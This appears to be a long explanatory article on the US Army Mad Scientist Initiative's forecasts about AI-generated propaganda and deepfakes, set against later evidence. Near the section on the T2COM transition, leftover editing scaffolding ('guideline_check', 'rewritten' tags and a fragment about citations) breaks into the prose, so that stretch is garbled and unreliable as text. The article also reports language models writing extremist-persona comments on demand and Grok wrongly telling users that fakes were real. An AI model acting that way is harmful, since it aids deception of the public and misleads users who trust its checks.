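# AI-enabled disinformation and deepfakes in the US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative, and Allison Winer's part in it

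## What was the Mad Scientist Initiative, and what did Allison Winer say about deepfakes?

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a small US Army office that gathers ideas about future war, mostly from people outside the Army. It holds conferences, runs writing contests, produces a podcast and publishes a blog, the Mad Scientist Laboratory. Its subject is the operational environment, the Army's term for all the conditions in which its forces will have to act. From 2018, its contributors warned that artificial intelligence (AI) would mass-produce tailored propaganda and make video and text hard to trust.

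Allison Winer was the initiative's deputy director for engagement in the late 2010s. Her job was to find experts and connect them with the Army. In her recorded interviews, she discusses that work but doesn't mention deepfakes or offer a theory of disinformation. The closest statement from the office's leadership came in May 2020 from Allison Kuntzman, a deputy director.

### Basic terms

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive people. Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio clip in which a person appears to say or do something they never said or did.

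An invented case in *The Deep Fakes Are Coming*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, helps to distinguish deepfakes from ordinary disinformation. A friend sends you a link to a fake video of Kim Jong Un giving a speech on the fragility of democracy. If the forger had instead written a false news story about the speech, that would be ordinary disinformation, and you would have to decide whether to trust the reporter. With the deepfake, there is no reporter to doubt because you seem to have watched the speech yourself.

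Not every deepfake is disinformation, though. The director Jordan Peele, for example, made a well-known fake video of Barack Obama to warn the public about the technique.

The military treats disinformation and deepfakes as part of information operations, which are efforts to influence or disrupt an adversary's decisions while protecting one's own. War Room's interest in deepfakes grew out of this field, since a fake video of a commander giving orders is a direct attempt to influence the other side's decisions. Cognitive warfare, a newer and disputed term, covers sustained efforts to change how people perceive, reason and decide.

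### The office and its parent commands

The initiative first ran from 2000 to 2010 and ended because of the continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq, according to GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army’s Mad Scientists?*, an undated profile apparently from early 2018. By 2014 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) was turning back to the longer-term future, and it relaunched the programme in 2015. Some accounts leave out the first run, including DVIDS's *Carderock's Mad Scientist Tells Army Culture Affects Future*, a 2016 article from the military's media service that dates the programme from early 2015.

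The relaunched version belonged to TRADOC's intelligence staff, which the Army calls the G-2. The G-2's information paper *Insights from 2015 Mad Scientist Conferences* records two conferences, in April and October 2015, and describes the events as part of the staff's continuous study of the future operational environment.

GovCIO Media reported that the office had a team of five, a mix of civil servants and contractors, led by Lee Grubbs, a retired military intelligence officer who had stayed on as a civilian. Grubbs called the team "connective tissue" and thought of the wider network as a virtual think tank. The initiative was meant to imagine the period from 2030 to 2050. Grubbs looked outside the Department of Defense because he believed most of the knowledge that would matter was there.

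Grubbs was still director in December 2024, when Melling (2024) reported in *Army Mad Scientist Initiative advances goal to assess, analyze the operational environment* on a wargaming conference that the office had held with Georgetown University's wargaming society. The Army inactivated the office's parent command, TRADOC, on 26 September 2025 (Borgeson, 2025, *Turning the page*) and activated its successor, the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), on 2 October 2025 (Borgeson, 2025, *Transformation and Training Command activated*).

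text's citations, if at all, and none was needed.
- The result is still one paragraph.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The initiative survived the change. Its blog now uses T2COM's web address, and in September 2026 *Sabotage as a Service* (Chauhan, 2026) introduced a guest writer there as an analyst on the new command's G-2 staff. The office also started a virtual speaker series in April 2026 (Small Wars Journal, *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series*, 2026). The first speaker was Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory. On 8 October 2026 Chauhan posted the blog's entry number 595, *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), an essay by James Giordano and Elise Annett on AI in military command. The blog began around the end of 2017, so it has averaged slightly more than one post a week.

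### How an idea got in

Conferences were the most selective route. About 125 people received invitations to each one, GovCIO Media reported, but the sessions were unclassified, so the team streamed them live and an average of 500 more people joined online, with a moderated chat. The recordings then went on the web. The name was part of the recruiting. A speaker called Jensen, from the Navy's Carderock research centre, told DVIDS that "Mad Scientist" was a hook to interest big thinkers, and that everyone invited to speak or sit on a panel officially became one. (Jensen, whose talk was about culture, suggested "mad culturalist".)

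Open calls for ideas let more people contribute. TRADOC's *Mad Scientist Fall 2017 Call for Ideas* (2017) invited research papers of up to 5,000 words, or an imagined "Soldier's Letter from the Frontline" of up to 2,000 words or five minutes of video. Its eight topics included robotics, leaders and AI, and moral dilemmas in future warfare, but not disinformation.

The fiction contests were more open-ended. TRADOC G-2's *Mad Scientist Writing Competition Flyer* asked for "unorthodox" ideas that the Army was not already considering. It promised one winner a trip to a conference in August 2017 and a short video based on the winning paper. A 2019 contest drew 77 entries from inside and outside the Defense Department, according to a note above Chadwick (2019), a semi-finalist's story in *Mad Science Fiction*.

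The initiative's blog took guest posts from the start. It was two months old at the time of GovCIO Media's profile and had published about five guest writers. Grubbs wanted contributions that differed from the team's own thinking and was considering having a resident contrarian. One early guest, Major Chris Telley, argued in *Influence at Machine Speed* (Telley, 2018) that defence professionals had to understand AI as a tool of information operations.

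Grubbs gave GovCIO Media an example of how the team developed an idea. The Army had asked the team how Army bases would support a conflict in 2030–2050. The team used smart cities as an analogy and brought engineers, security experts and officials to a conference on them in 2017. It also put out a call for ideas about future bases and planned a second conference for the following June. Grubbs expected the year's work to produce an investment framework and pilot projects.

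U.S. Army (2018) credited the 2017 conferences with helping to develop its Robotics and Autonomy Strategy and its Multi-Domain Battle concept, a plan for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. The Army was describing its own programme, and its account doesn't show how much any one conference changed. It does show what the office cared about at the time. The Army's summary of the conferences covers robots, contests between algorithms, and the merging of biology with computing, but not propaganda.

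Nothing that came in through these routes was Army policy. *Biostorm* (DeCapite, 2018), a story in a Mad Scientist series, carries a notice that its authors' views do not necessarily reflect those of the Army. West Point's Modern War Institute ran a story from the 2019 contest, *Jonathan Roper, Traveling Consultant* (Wilson, 2019), on a site that labels all its articles unofficial opinion. The blog has a disclaimer page.

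These notices matter because some of the posts make sweeping claims. In September 2026, *Non-Kinetic Warfare and a Way Ahead* (Chauhan, 2026) introduced an essay by Stefan Banach, a retired colonel, who holds that the United States has been fighting a global "non-kinetic war" (one waged without physical force) since the Second World War and who wants a new Hague Convention to govern it. The Army published that argument without adopting it. A warning on the blog is good evidence of what a particular officer, scholar or novelist feared, and of what an intelligence staff thought worth circulating, but weak evidence of what the Army believed or planned.

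### Winer's job and her remarks

GovCIO Media described Winer as the deputy director who led engagement, connecting the Army with outside experts, communities and events. For a given topic, the team would invite generals, academics, company leaders and think-tank heads, some of whom lacked the contacts to reach one another. "With intention, we build the audience from the ground up," said Winer, who made a point of including people who worked in the field. Both the contest flyer and the autumn 2017 call for ideas listed her as the recipient for submissions.

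Winer's fullest remarks appear in an Army News Service article, *Mad Scientist initiative helps illustrate 'realm of the possible'* (Suits, 2019). She said the initiative sat inside both TRADOC and Army Futures Command and existed to address opportunities and challenges in the Army's near, middle and distant future. She described the blog and the office's social media accounts as crowdsourcing tools for polling an audience or starting a conversation about a topic that mattered to the Army. She also defended the fiction contests, saying that science fiction was "just plain-on cool" and serves as "a kind of forecasting", a way to picture possible futures.

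Winer had made a stronger version of the forecasting claim two years earlier with her colleague Luke Shabro. In *U.S. Army TRADOC Mad Scientist Sci-Fi Stories*, Shabro and Winer (2017) called science fiction "historically predictive" and pointed to the smart devices and video calls in *Star Trek* and *Back to the Future*. The claim deserves some care because they cited only predictions that came true.

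At least one invited writer was doubtful too. Liptak went to a Mad Scientist conference on how the Army would train soldiers in 2050, where he was asked to say how science fiction might help. He wrote in *Engaging the Future* that the genre "really isn't good at answering that". Winer's 2019 wording is easier to defend because it refers to possible futures rather than likely ones. Her colleague Matt Santaspirt, an intelligence representative from Army Futures Command, told Suits much the same, saying that nobody can predict the future and that the aim was "to be less wrong than our adversary".

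The first contest opened in November 2016 and drew more than 150 stories from ten countries, including Russia and Ukraine. Shabro and Winer looked for recurring ideas in them. Drones were the most common technology, followed by head-up displays and virtual reality, human enhancement, advanced AI and new materials. This tally is useful as a record of what the writers were thinking about in the winter of 2016–17, but it doesn't measure how likely the futures they imagined were.

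Their summary has only one sentence about information, which says that the "constant battle for and over information" often decided who won. Deepfakes do not come up. In these stories, humans trusted the AI, and it helped soldiers understand a situation and make decisions. The later worry was almost the opposite, that AI would leave soldiers unable to trust what they saw.

Right after Winer's remark about crowdsourcing, Suits's article lists some findings from a recent conference. One is that fake news, together with hyper-connectivity (the linking of nearly everyone and everything to networks), is changing the nature of information warfare. Readers could easily credit this finding to Winer, but Suits does not quote her saying it. It came from a conference on disruptive technology at the University of Texas at Austin, which TRADOC's *Mad Scientist Disruption and the Future Operational Environment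 Conference Agenda* dates to 24–25 April 2019. So by that spring, the office's list of conclusions included fake news, alongside findings about limits on autonomous machines and crowding in space.

### Kuntzman's warning of May 2020

A year later, on 20 May 2020, the initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security Studies held an online discussion devoted to weaponized information, the initiative's label for information used to harm an opponent's trust, decisions or will. The guest was the novelist Vincent O'Neil. Miller (2020) covered the discussion for the Army in *Information Disruption Industry will impact the future Operational Environment* and quoted Kuntzman, the initiative's deputy director, who warned that "a comprehensive assault on authenticity" could come in the near future.

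Kuntzman named four means of assault: deepfakes, artificial influencers (invented personalities with social media followings), news and dialogue written by AI, and virtual or augmented reality. In the one sentence quoted, Kuntzman does not say who would mount the assault or how anyone might stop it, and "could" leaves open whether it would happen.

The warning can be attributed only to Kuntzman. Kuntzman and Winer had the same first name and nearly the same post, but neither Miller nor the earlier articles about Winer say they were the same person. Their similar titles don't settle the question, because more than one person was called deputy director. WTKR, a Virginia television station, introduced Luke Shabro as the initiative's deputy director in March 2019, two months before Suits called Winer its deputy director of engagement.

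The idea was probably shared within the office. Mad Scientist Laboratory's *The Death of Authenticity* (2021), a post from the initiative's blog that another site reprinted in January 2021, uses very similar language. It names three technologies that could together bring about a "post-truth era": deepfakes, computer-generated faces and bodies, and AI writing. Unlike Kuntzman's sentence, it also explains the purpose of an assault on authenticity, which it uses to mean full trustworthiness. The attacker may not need to change anyone's opinion, because wearing down trust in institutions and spreading doubt is enough to make the other side hesitate while the attacker gets what it wants.

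## How did contributors expect AI to change propaganda, and has it?

Contributors to the Mad Scientist Initiative's blog expected AI to produce propaganda in enormous volume, tailored to each reader and backed by convincing fake video. AI has increased the volume. Russian, Chinese and Iranian propagandists now use it to write articles and make images and video, and in experiments chatbots change people's minds more than campaign advertisements do. But the known campaigns have mostly attracted little genuine engagement, and researchers have not yet found good evidence of one that tailors messages to individuals on a large scale.

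### Telley's forecast

Chris Telley, an Army information operations officer, set out the idea in *Influence at Machine Speed*, a guest post that was on the blog by May 2018. The Association of the United States Army published a fuller version, *The Influence Machine* (Telley, 2018), that October.

Telley started from online advertising, where advertisers already used people's habits to bid automatically for the chance to show them a particular advert. An AI with more data, such as a person's social media posts, purchases and phone location, could predict what that person would respond to. Software could then write text to match, or make a fake video, and automated accounts (bots) would deliver the material repeatedly.

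The last step was feedback. In the blog post, a chatbot befriends a person and uses feedback to train their responses, helped by people's tendency to respond best to content they agree with. In October, Telley added feedback to the operator. Each click on a piece of propaganda provides tracking data and part of a map of the person's contacts, which help the operator plan further operations. This makes the process a loop that could improve as it runs.

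Telley thought the pieces already existed and an adversary only had to put them together, but for text this overestimated the technology of 2018. The post's example was Narrative Science, whose software turned sports statistics and share prices into readable stories. Telley thought it could write disinformation just as easily. However, the software worked from data such as a table of scores, and there is no such data behind a false story about a corrupt politician. Propagandists needed software that could write freely about anything, which came a little later.

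### What 25,000 tweets a day measures

To show the scale of the problem, Telley compared the New York Times with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts. The newspaper sent about 300 tweets a day from about a dozen accounts, while the agency sent 25,000 a day.

That ratio compares how many tweets each posted, not how many people saw them or changed their minds. If each newspaper tweet appeared on 100,000 screens and each Russian tweet on 100 (invented numbers), the newspaper would get 30 million views a day and the agency 2.5 million.

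Output figures also depend on what people count. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts Russian output during the 2016 US election at almost 1,000 items a week at its height, from 400 people at the agency. Telley's figure works out at 175,000 tweets a week, so the two counts must cover different things. The paper also estimates that the operation reached 126 million users on Facebook alone, but notes that researchers still debate its impact.

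Telley called the agency's bots "low-tech curators" that collected and displayed material, so the 25,000 tweets weren't a product of advanced AI, either. The figure is best read as a baseline for what a well-staffed organisation could do before it had software that could write text.

### Was propaganda a more pressing threat than drones or nuclear war?

The blog post opens with the claim that AI-enabled information operations are a "more pressing strategic threat" than "slaughter-bots" (armed drones) or even a nuclear war escalated by algorithms. In the May 2018 copy, the editor's introduction runs straight into the main text, so the editor may have written this sentence. But in October, Telley similarly ranked automated influence above the more lethal uses of AI.

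Telley's case against drones was mainly about distance and politics. A drone swarm flies a few miles at most, and someone has to transport it first. A meme can cross the world almost instantly, and up to 3.9 billion people might be online to see it on a given day. Terrorists could not defeat the United States with drones, and a drone attack by another country would be an act of war, which America's rivals wanted to avoid. Propaganda could instead weaken the public's will to resist enough that the government would not respond to aggression.

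This argument wrongly compares the number of people a meme could reach with the number a weapon would kill. Telley's best evidence of an effect is that Russian-run Facebook accounts generated more than 60 protests in the United States. That was a serious intrusion, but it did not come close to stopping the government from defending itself. Small drones, meanwhile, have become one of the main weapons in the war in Ukraine.

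The nuclear comparison is weaker still, because Telley exempted thermonuclear weapons from the October paper's comparison of how many people each weapon can affect, and neither text includes an estimate of how likely an AI-driven nuclear escalation is. Influence operations were clearly the more likely threat, since they were already happening, but even a small chance of nuclear war could be the greater danger.

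Telley's claim that the Pentagon had neglected the problem was better supported. By Telley's figures, the Pentagon was spending almost $7 billion a year on robotics and practically nothing on automated influence.

### How people made the fakes in 2019, and what has changed

The second forecast, *The Death of Authenticity: New Era Information Warfare*, probably appeared in mid-2019, about a year before Kuntzman warned of an assault on authenticity. The January 2021 copy is later, but the forecast was entry 149 on the blog, and the findings from the April 2019 conference in Austin were entry 142. The three technologies that Mad Scientist Laboratory warned about each worked differently.

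The name "deepfake" came from an anonymous Reddit user who began posting face-swapped celebrity pornography in November 2017, according to Knowable Magazine. Deepfake software learns a person's face from pictures, then redraws it over someone else's performance. Jordan Peele's Obama video, for example, combines Obama's face with Peele's performance. An early system from Berkeley, which transferred whole-body movements, needed 20 minutes of video. Duke SSRI's *Don't Believe Your Eyes (or Ears)* describes a method for faces that needs at most 16 images. It first learns how eyes, noses, mouths and jaws move in general, so it has less to learn about the victim.

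AI-generated faces usually came from a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs trained against each other. One program produces faces, and the other estimates whether each is a real photograph. The first uses those estimates to remove signs of forgery until its fakes pass as real. These portraits suit fake accounts because they show people who don't exist, so there is no original photo for anyone to find.

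The new tool for generating text in 2019 was GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, so it can continue any opening a user gives it. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a study in which GPT-2 wrote foreign policy news from a New York Times text, and readers rated the results, on average, only marginally less credible than the original.

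The biggest change since then is that these jobs take much less skill. A user can now get a picture, video or article by describing it in ordinary words, and commercial services supply synthetic presenters and voices. During Iran's 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel, Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video that exaggerated military capabilities, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026).

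### AI has raised output

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that switched to AI while it was running. It posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles from other sites, mostly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the published text sometimes contained notes from the model, including one that described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump.

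*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after the switch. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the study used the busier period before that as its baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. Other things may also have changed at the site then, and nobody outside knows what the operation cost, so the study can't show exactly how much of the increase came from AI or how much money it saved.

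Wack and colleagues then tested whether the articles' persuasiveness had changed. They showed American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analyzed responses from 880 of them. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. So AI let the site publish far more without a detectable loss of persuasiveness. Telley had expected AI to make propaganda more persuasive, but the study found no sign of this.

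An operator can do this with a model small enough to run on consumer hardware, where no provider can watch or cut off the user. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested four such models. Each played eight political characters, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter. Each character replied to 180 Reddit discussions twice, once directly and once to rebut another user's comment. The models produced all 11,520 replies without refusing a request.

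The models also stayed in character, with median scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5. Their replies became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument. For the far-left and far-right characters, the share of replies rated extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model. But Olejnik used an AI judge rather than human readers to score the replies, and that judge was a version of one of the four models under test. The experiment is good evidence that cheap models will write partisan comments on demand, but it didn't measure whether anyone would read or believe them.

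### Finding an audience has been harder

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine influence operations, most of them linked to Russia or China, for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. AI had made the operations faster and larger, but the material was generally poor, with bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and watermarks left on AI-generated profile pictures. CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes published its AI prompts by mistake. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) describes CopyCop as the main outlet for a wider pro-Russian operation, Storm-1516.

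Engagement was usually low. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, for example, accounts from the Russia-aligned Operation Undercut posted AI-made cartoons and videos accusing the president of corruption. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw almost no reaction outside the operation's own network and the accounts that regularly amplified it.

Low engagement doesn't always mean a small audience. Shadow Play, a group of pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. That is reason for suspicion, but many people watch videos without commenting. They also report that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, considered CopyCop's operation highly visible even though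 its posts got little engagement. Researchers can review only the operations they have caught, which are probably the clumsier ones.

Broader evidence is consistent with this. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world or more effective than human-made content. Only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. That share may be too low if the people flagging content miss convincing fakes.

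A false story can still reach a large audience. DC Weekly's claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the site's rewritten news served mainly to make invented stories like this one look respectable. If so, AI helped the lie spread by making the website look busy and normal, a smaller role than Telley expected.

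### AI persuades people who are paying attention

In experiments, AI has become very persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the larger one, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Others watched a 30–60 second video of a human making the case, or an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and the human video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study.

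The comparison favours the chatbots somewhat, because a typical conversation contained about 600 words from the AI, far more argument than fits in a short advert. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the larger experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI also changed what people did, raising the share who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour, so opinion surveys may miss AI's ability to mobilise people who already agree. That matters for Telley's argument because it cited Russia's success in getting Americans to turn up at protests.

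These participants had all agreed to take part, but a propagandist has to win the attention of people scrolling past. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI had an advantage in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, but cautions that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when trying to influence a mass audience.

Telley's emphasis on repetition has some support. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, an effect that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes as well established. But the same person has to see the claim more than once, so repetition also depends on finding an audience.

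### Personal data and feedback remain the weak links

Telley expected personal data to give AI propaganda much of its power. The evidence is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but also large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, so an operator who misjudges a target may do better with a generic message.

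In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and concluded that extra training for persuasion and better prompts were likely to matter more than personalisation. The training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

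This result gives some support to the feedback part of Telley's forecast, since it shows that developers can train a model to persuade better. It doesn't show that propagandists can use an audience's reactions to improve a live campaign. DC Weekly's operators had AI score articles, apparently to choose which ones to publish, but the surviving notes describe how important the news was, not how readers had responded. *IO Factory* (2026) follows an AI campaign in a simulation, from its first posts to measured changes in an audience of simulated civilians.

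The closest known attempt at the full system comes from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In leaked documents, GoLaxy claims to collect data on people, build profiles of them and write messages to suit them for large influence operations. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign in practice.

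## How was false content expected to harm soldiers, commanders and society?

Contributors to the Mad Scientist Initiative mostly feared a loss of trust. They thought people who saw enough falsehoods would stop trying to work out what was true, and that the damage would spread from the public to military commands and alliances. Some also warned about corrupted data sending units to the wrong place, faked videos of prisoners of war, and campaigns that would hurt recruitment. AI fakes have since reached millions of viewers in wartime and made it easier to dismiss real evidence, but no publicly known fake has made an army surrender or broken a chain of command.

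### The 2020 events

Several of these ideas came up at Weaponized Information, a series of online events that ran from 20 May to 21 July 2020. Mad Scientist Initiative (2020) lists Georgetown University and the University at Albany's Center for Advanced Red Teaming as the academic co-sponsors. The speakers included novelists, RAND Corporation researchers and State Department staff. The audience also took part in a wargame about exploiting a natural disaster in Southeast Asia.

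The Mad Scientist Initiative's programme for the closing day, *Mad Scientist Weaponized Information Virtual Conference* (2020), shows that the office looked widely for speakers. Keith Law, a baseball writer, opened the first session with a talk on decision-making. Kara Frederick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, spoke on "Assault on Authenticity", the phrase Allison Kuntzman had used two months earlier.

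### Repetition, resemblance and first impressions

RAND researchers Marek Posard and Christopher Paul spoke on 3 June about how falsehoods could damage a whole society. The U.S. Army's *Fact vs. Falsehood will impact the Operational Environment* (2020) summarises their argument, which begins with weaknesses in how people judge information. A propagandist with many accounts can make a claim seem true by repeating it, because quantity can outweigh quality. People look for information from others who are "like them", and a propagandist can pose as one of them on social media. People also absorb the first version of a story easily and then hesitate to accept a correction.

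None of this requires AI. Paul and Posard's earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Manufacturing of Reality*, describes a Soviet research programme on "reflexive control", which means feeding people information that leads them to choose what you want. Its example is from October 1993, when rebel lawmakers had occupied the Russian parliament. The authorities let the rebels take over a police communications post, then used its secure channel to transmit fake conversations about a plan to storm the building. A rebel leader heard them and urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave the authorities a justification for storming the parliament.

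Tricks like this took careful preparation and worked on only a few people at a time. Paul and Posard expected AI to reduce this work, because software could try out messages on many people, record their reactions and send the most effective messages to similar people. They noted that Russian operatives had made about 80,000 Facebook posts in the two years before the 2016 US election, apparently with little automation. They thought machines might achieve the same reach in days or weeks.

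Repetition has the best support of the three psychological premises, provided that the same people keep seeing the claim. But Paul and Posard's opening example doesn't test this premise. In a 2016 survey, a third of Americans said they believed the government was hiding what it knew about the "North Dakota Crash", an event the researchers had invented. Nobody could have heard the story repeatedly, so the answers may show a general distrust of government or a habit of agreeing with survey questions.

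Propagandists act on the idea that people trust those who resemble them. Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that in March 2026 Clemson University researchers identified about 60 accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Some posed as Latinas from Texas or California, and others as people from the British Isles. They posted about immigration and Scottish independence until the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, then switched to supporting the Iranian regime. The disguises show what the operators thought would work, but not whether it did. The chatbot experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that a persuader can succeed without resembling its audience.

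Research on deepfakes supports the third premise, that a first impression is hard to correct. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a study from January 2026, found that the videos still influenced people even when they came with a warning. Fakes can also resurface months after they first appear. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* debunked a video presented as new that had been online since at least March.

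### From a tired public to a damaged command

Posard and Paul expected constant falsehood to turn the American public's trust into mistrust. People would tire of checking what they read and lose the desire to think critically about it, even when it came from sources they trusted. The researchers warned that this could harm the Defense Department's command and control and America's relations with its allies, since both depend on trust.

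The war with Iran offers some support for the first part of this chain. Officials said that a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly children, and preliminary investigations found that the United States was probably responsible. Iran's embassy in Austria then posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation Witness told Tuquero that exposing such fakes had helped people who denied the bombing. Some people also dismissed a real photograph of the victims' burial site as fake. According to Alimardani, people can now cast doubt on genuine evidence with almost no effort by calling it AI-made.

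Tools that people use to check images can add to the confusion. X's chatbot, Grok, wrongly told users that many AI-generated images and videos of the war were real, according to an Agence France-Presse report in The News, *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). These cases show how doubt can spread to true reports, but they don't measure how many people have stopped believing real footage.

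The link between public exhaustion and a damaged command is much less certain, and the Army's summary doesn't explain how one would lead to the other. Soldiers usually receive orders from people they know, over military channels that a forger on social media can't enter, and allied governments can check a story with each other privately. Public exhaustion could more plausibly do harm through politics, because a government whose voters no longer believe official claims may find it harder to join an ally's war. That would take a long time, and the effect of disinformation would be hard to separate from the other reasons voters distrust governments.

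### O'Neil's information disruption industry

Vincent O'Neil, a novelist and West Point graduate, was the runner-up in the initiative's 2020 writing contest with a scenario for 2035. Climateer Invest's *What The U.S. Army Is Thinking About* (2020) reposted part of the entry. In the scenario, companies collect ever more personal data, and a few shocking stories then turn resentment into action without any need for a foreign propagandist. Such a story might involve a stalker who uses tracking data to find and murder a victim of domestic violence, or an innocent person convicted with the help of misleading data.

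People start paying for protection, which creates an "information disruption industry". Hackers join it, as do former employees of the data collectors who know where their systems are weak. Some firms quietly alter the collected data, while others crash entire systems. Because so many systems depend on one another, the damage spreads to some that have nothing to do with personal data.

The Army would have to keep checking its data, and its equipment would fail at random. According to Miller, O'Neil said at the May 2020 event that disrupting satellite location could lead to "lost units, misdirected supplies, and errant ordnance". False information inserted into mapping software could do similar harm. Former soldiers might join the disruptors, bringing their knowledge of military systems.

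The scenario depends on public approval for a business that attacks other people's computers, which is illegal today. AI is not essential to it. Privacy companies have so far mostly stuck to legal services such as blocking trackers and requesting the deletion of data. The military consequences are more realistic than the industry that is supposed to cause them. In Ukraine, for example, Russian jamming has sent GPS-guided weapons off course.

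### Faked prisoners and a volunteer army

Faked videos of prisoners depend directly on AI. Kallberg and Hamilton (2021) described the danger of such videos in *US military must prepare for POW concerns in the deepfake era*, published by a defence news outlet. Both worked at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, outside the initiative. The Mad Scientist Laboratory also ran a post on prisoners of war and manipulated reality, probably in late 2021.

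A captor can record a prisoner's face and voice at will, an advantage most forgers lack. The artist Chris Ume needed two months to make his well-known Tom Cruise deepfakes, partly because he had no access to Cruise. Kallberg and Hamilton feared that a captor could publish a fake video in which the prisoner confesses to war crimes or begs for an end to the war, to distress families and weaken support at home. They also feared that a captor could show deepfakes to the prisoners themselves. A prisoner might recognise each one as a probable fake, but after years of isolation and pressure might come to accept them as real.

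In *POWs in the Age of the Internet*, Kallberg, Arnold and colleagues also warned that a future war between great powers could produce large numbers of prisoners, and that manipulated recordings could help a captor deflect complaints that it was breaking the legal rules on their treatment.

The first use has now appeared in a simpler form than Kallberg and Hamilton expected, without any prisoners. On 8 March 2026, Iran's top security official, Ali Larijani, claimed that Iran had captured American soldiers and that the United States was hiding it (Sharon, 2026, *Iran captures US soldiers?*). Pictures circulated of supposed Delta Force soldiers kneeling beside Iranian flags. Full Fact's *Viral images of ‘US soldiers captured in Iran’ are AI-generated* identified them as fakes from watermarks left by Google's AI tools and a future date in one picture. There were no credible reports of captured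 Americans at the time.

AI-generated videos of captured troops drew more than 5 million views before their removal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran’s AI disinformation campaign*. *Does this video show a US soldier crying* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that a single April post of an AI-generated soldier crying that she missed home got 4.4 million views. View counts don't show whether anyone's support for the war changed. Because these soldiers were invented, the fakes also couldn't show families a son or daughter they recognised, which was what Kallberg and Hamilton feared most. The second use, on prisoners in captivity, would be hard for outsiders to detect.

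In *Disinformation Threats to the All-Volunteer Force*, a 2022 episode of the initiative's podcast The Convergence, Major Joe Littell and Captain Maggie Smith, also of the Army Cyber Institute, discussed how information operations affect recruitment, retention and readiness. The United States has no draft, so its army depends on people choosing to join and stay. An adversary could weaken it in peacetime by making service look dangerous or dishonourable. The effect would be hard to isolate, because pay, the job market and young people's health also influence recruitment.

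### Boyer's account of cognitive warfare

In May 2026, Dorsel Boyer, an analyst on T2COM's intelligence staff, described a newer version of the threat in *Cognitive Warfare* (Boyer, 2026), the blog's entry 573. He says that software can now analyse the traces people leave online and quickly produce falsehoods tailored to each person. Adversaries can also manipulate the algorithms that shape what people see. Cheaper tools let proxies, groups that act on a state's behalf, run psychological campaigns that used to require more expertise.

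Boyer expects disinformation to harm commanders as well as the public. It makes situations more ambiguous, which makes decisions harder. Personalised messages can undermine soldiers' morale and unit cohesion, while other campaigns try to divide allies. He thinks Western forces make this easier by treating information operations as occasional events and putting cyber, psychological operations and public affairs in separate organisations.

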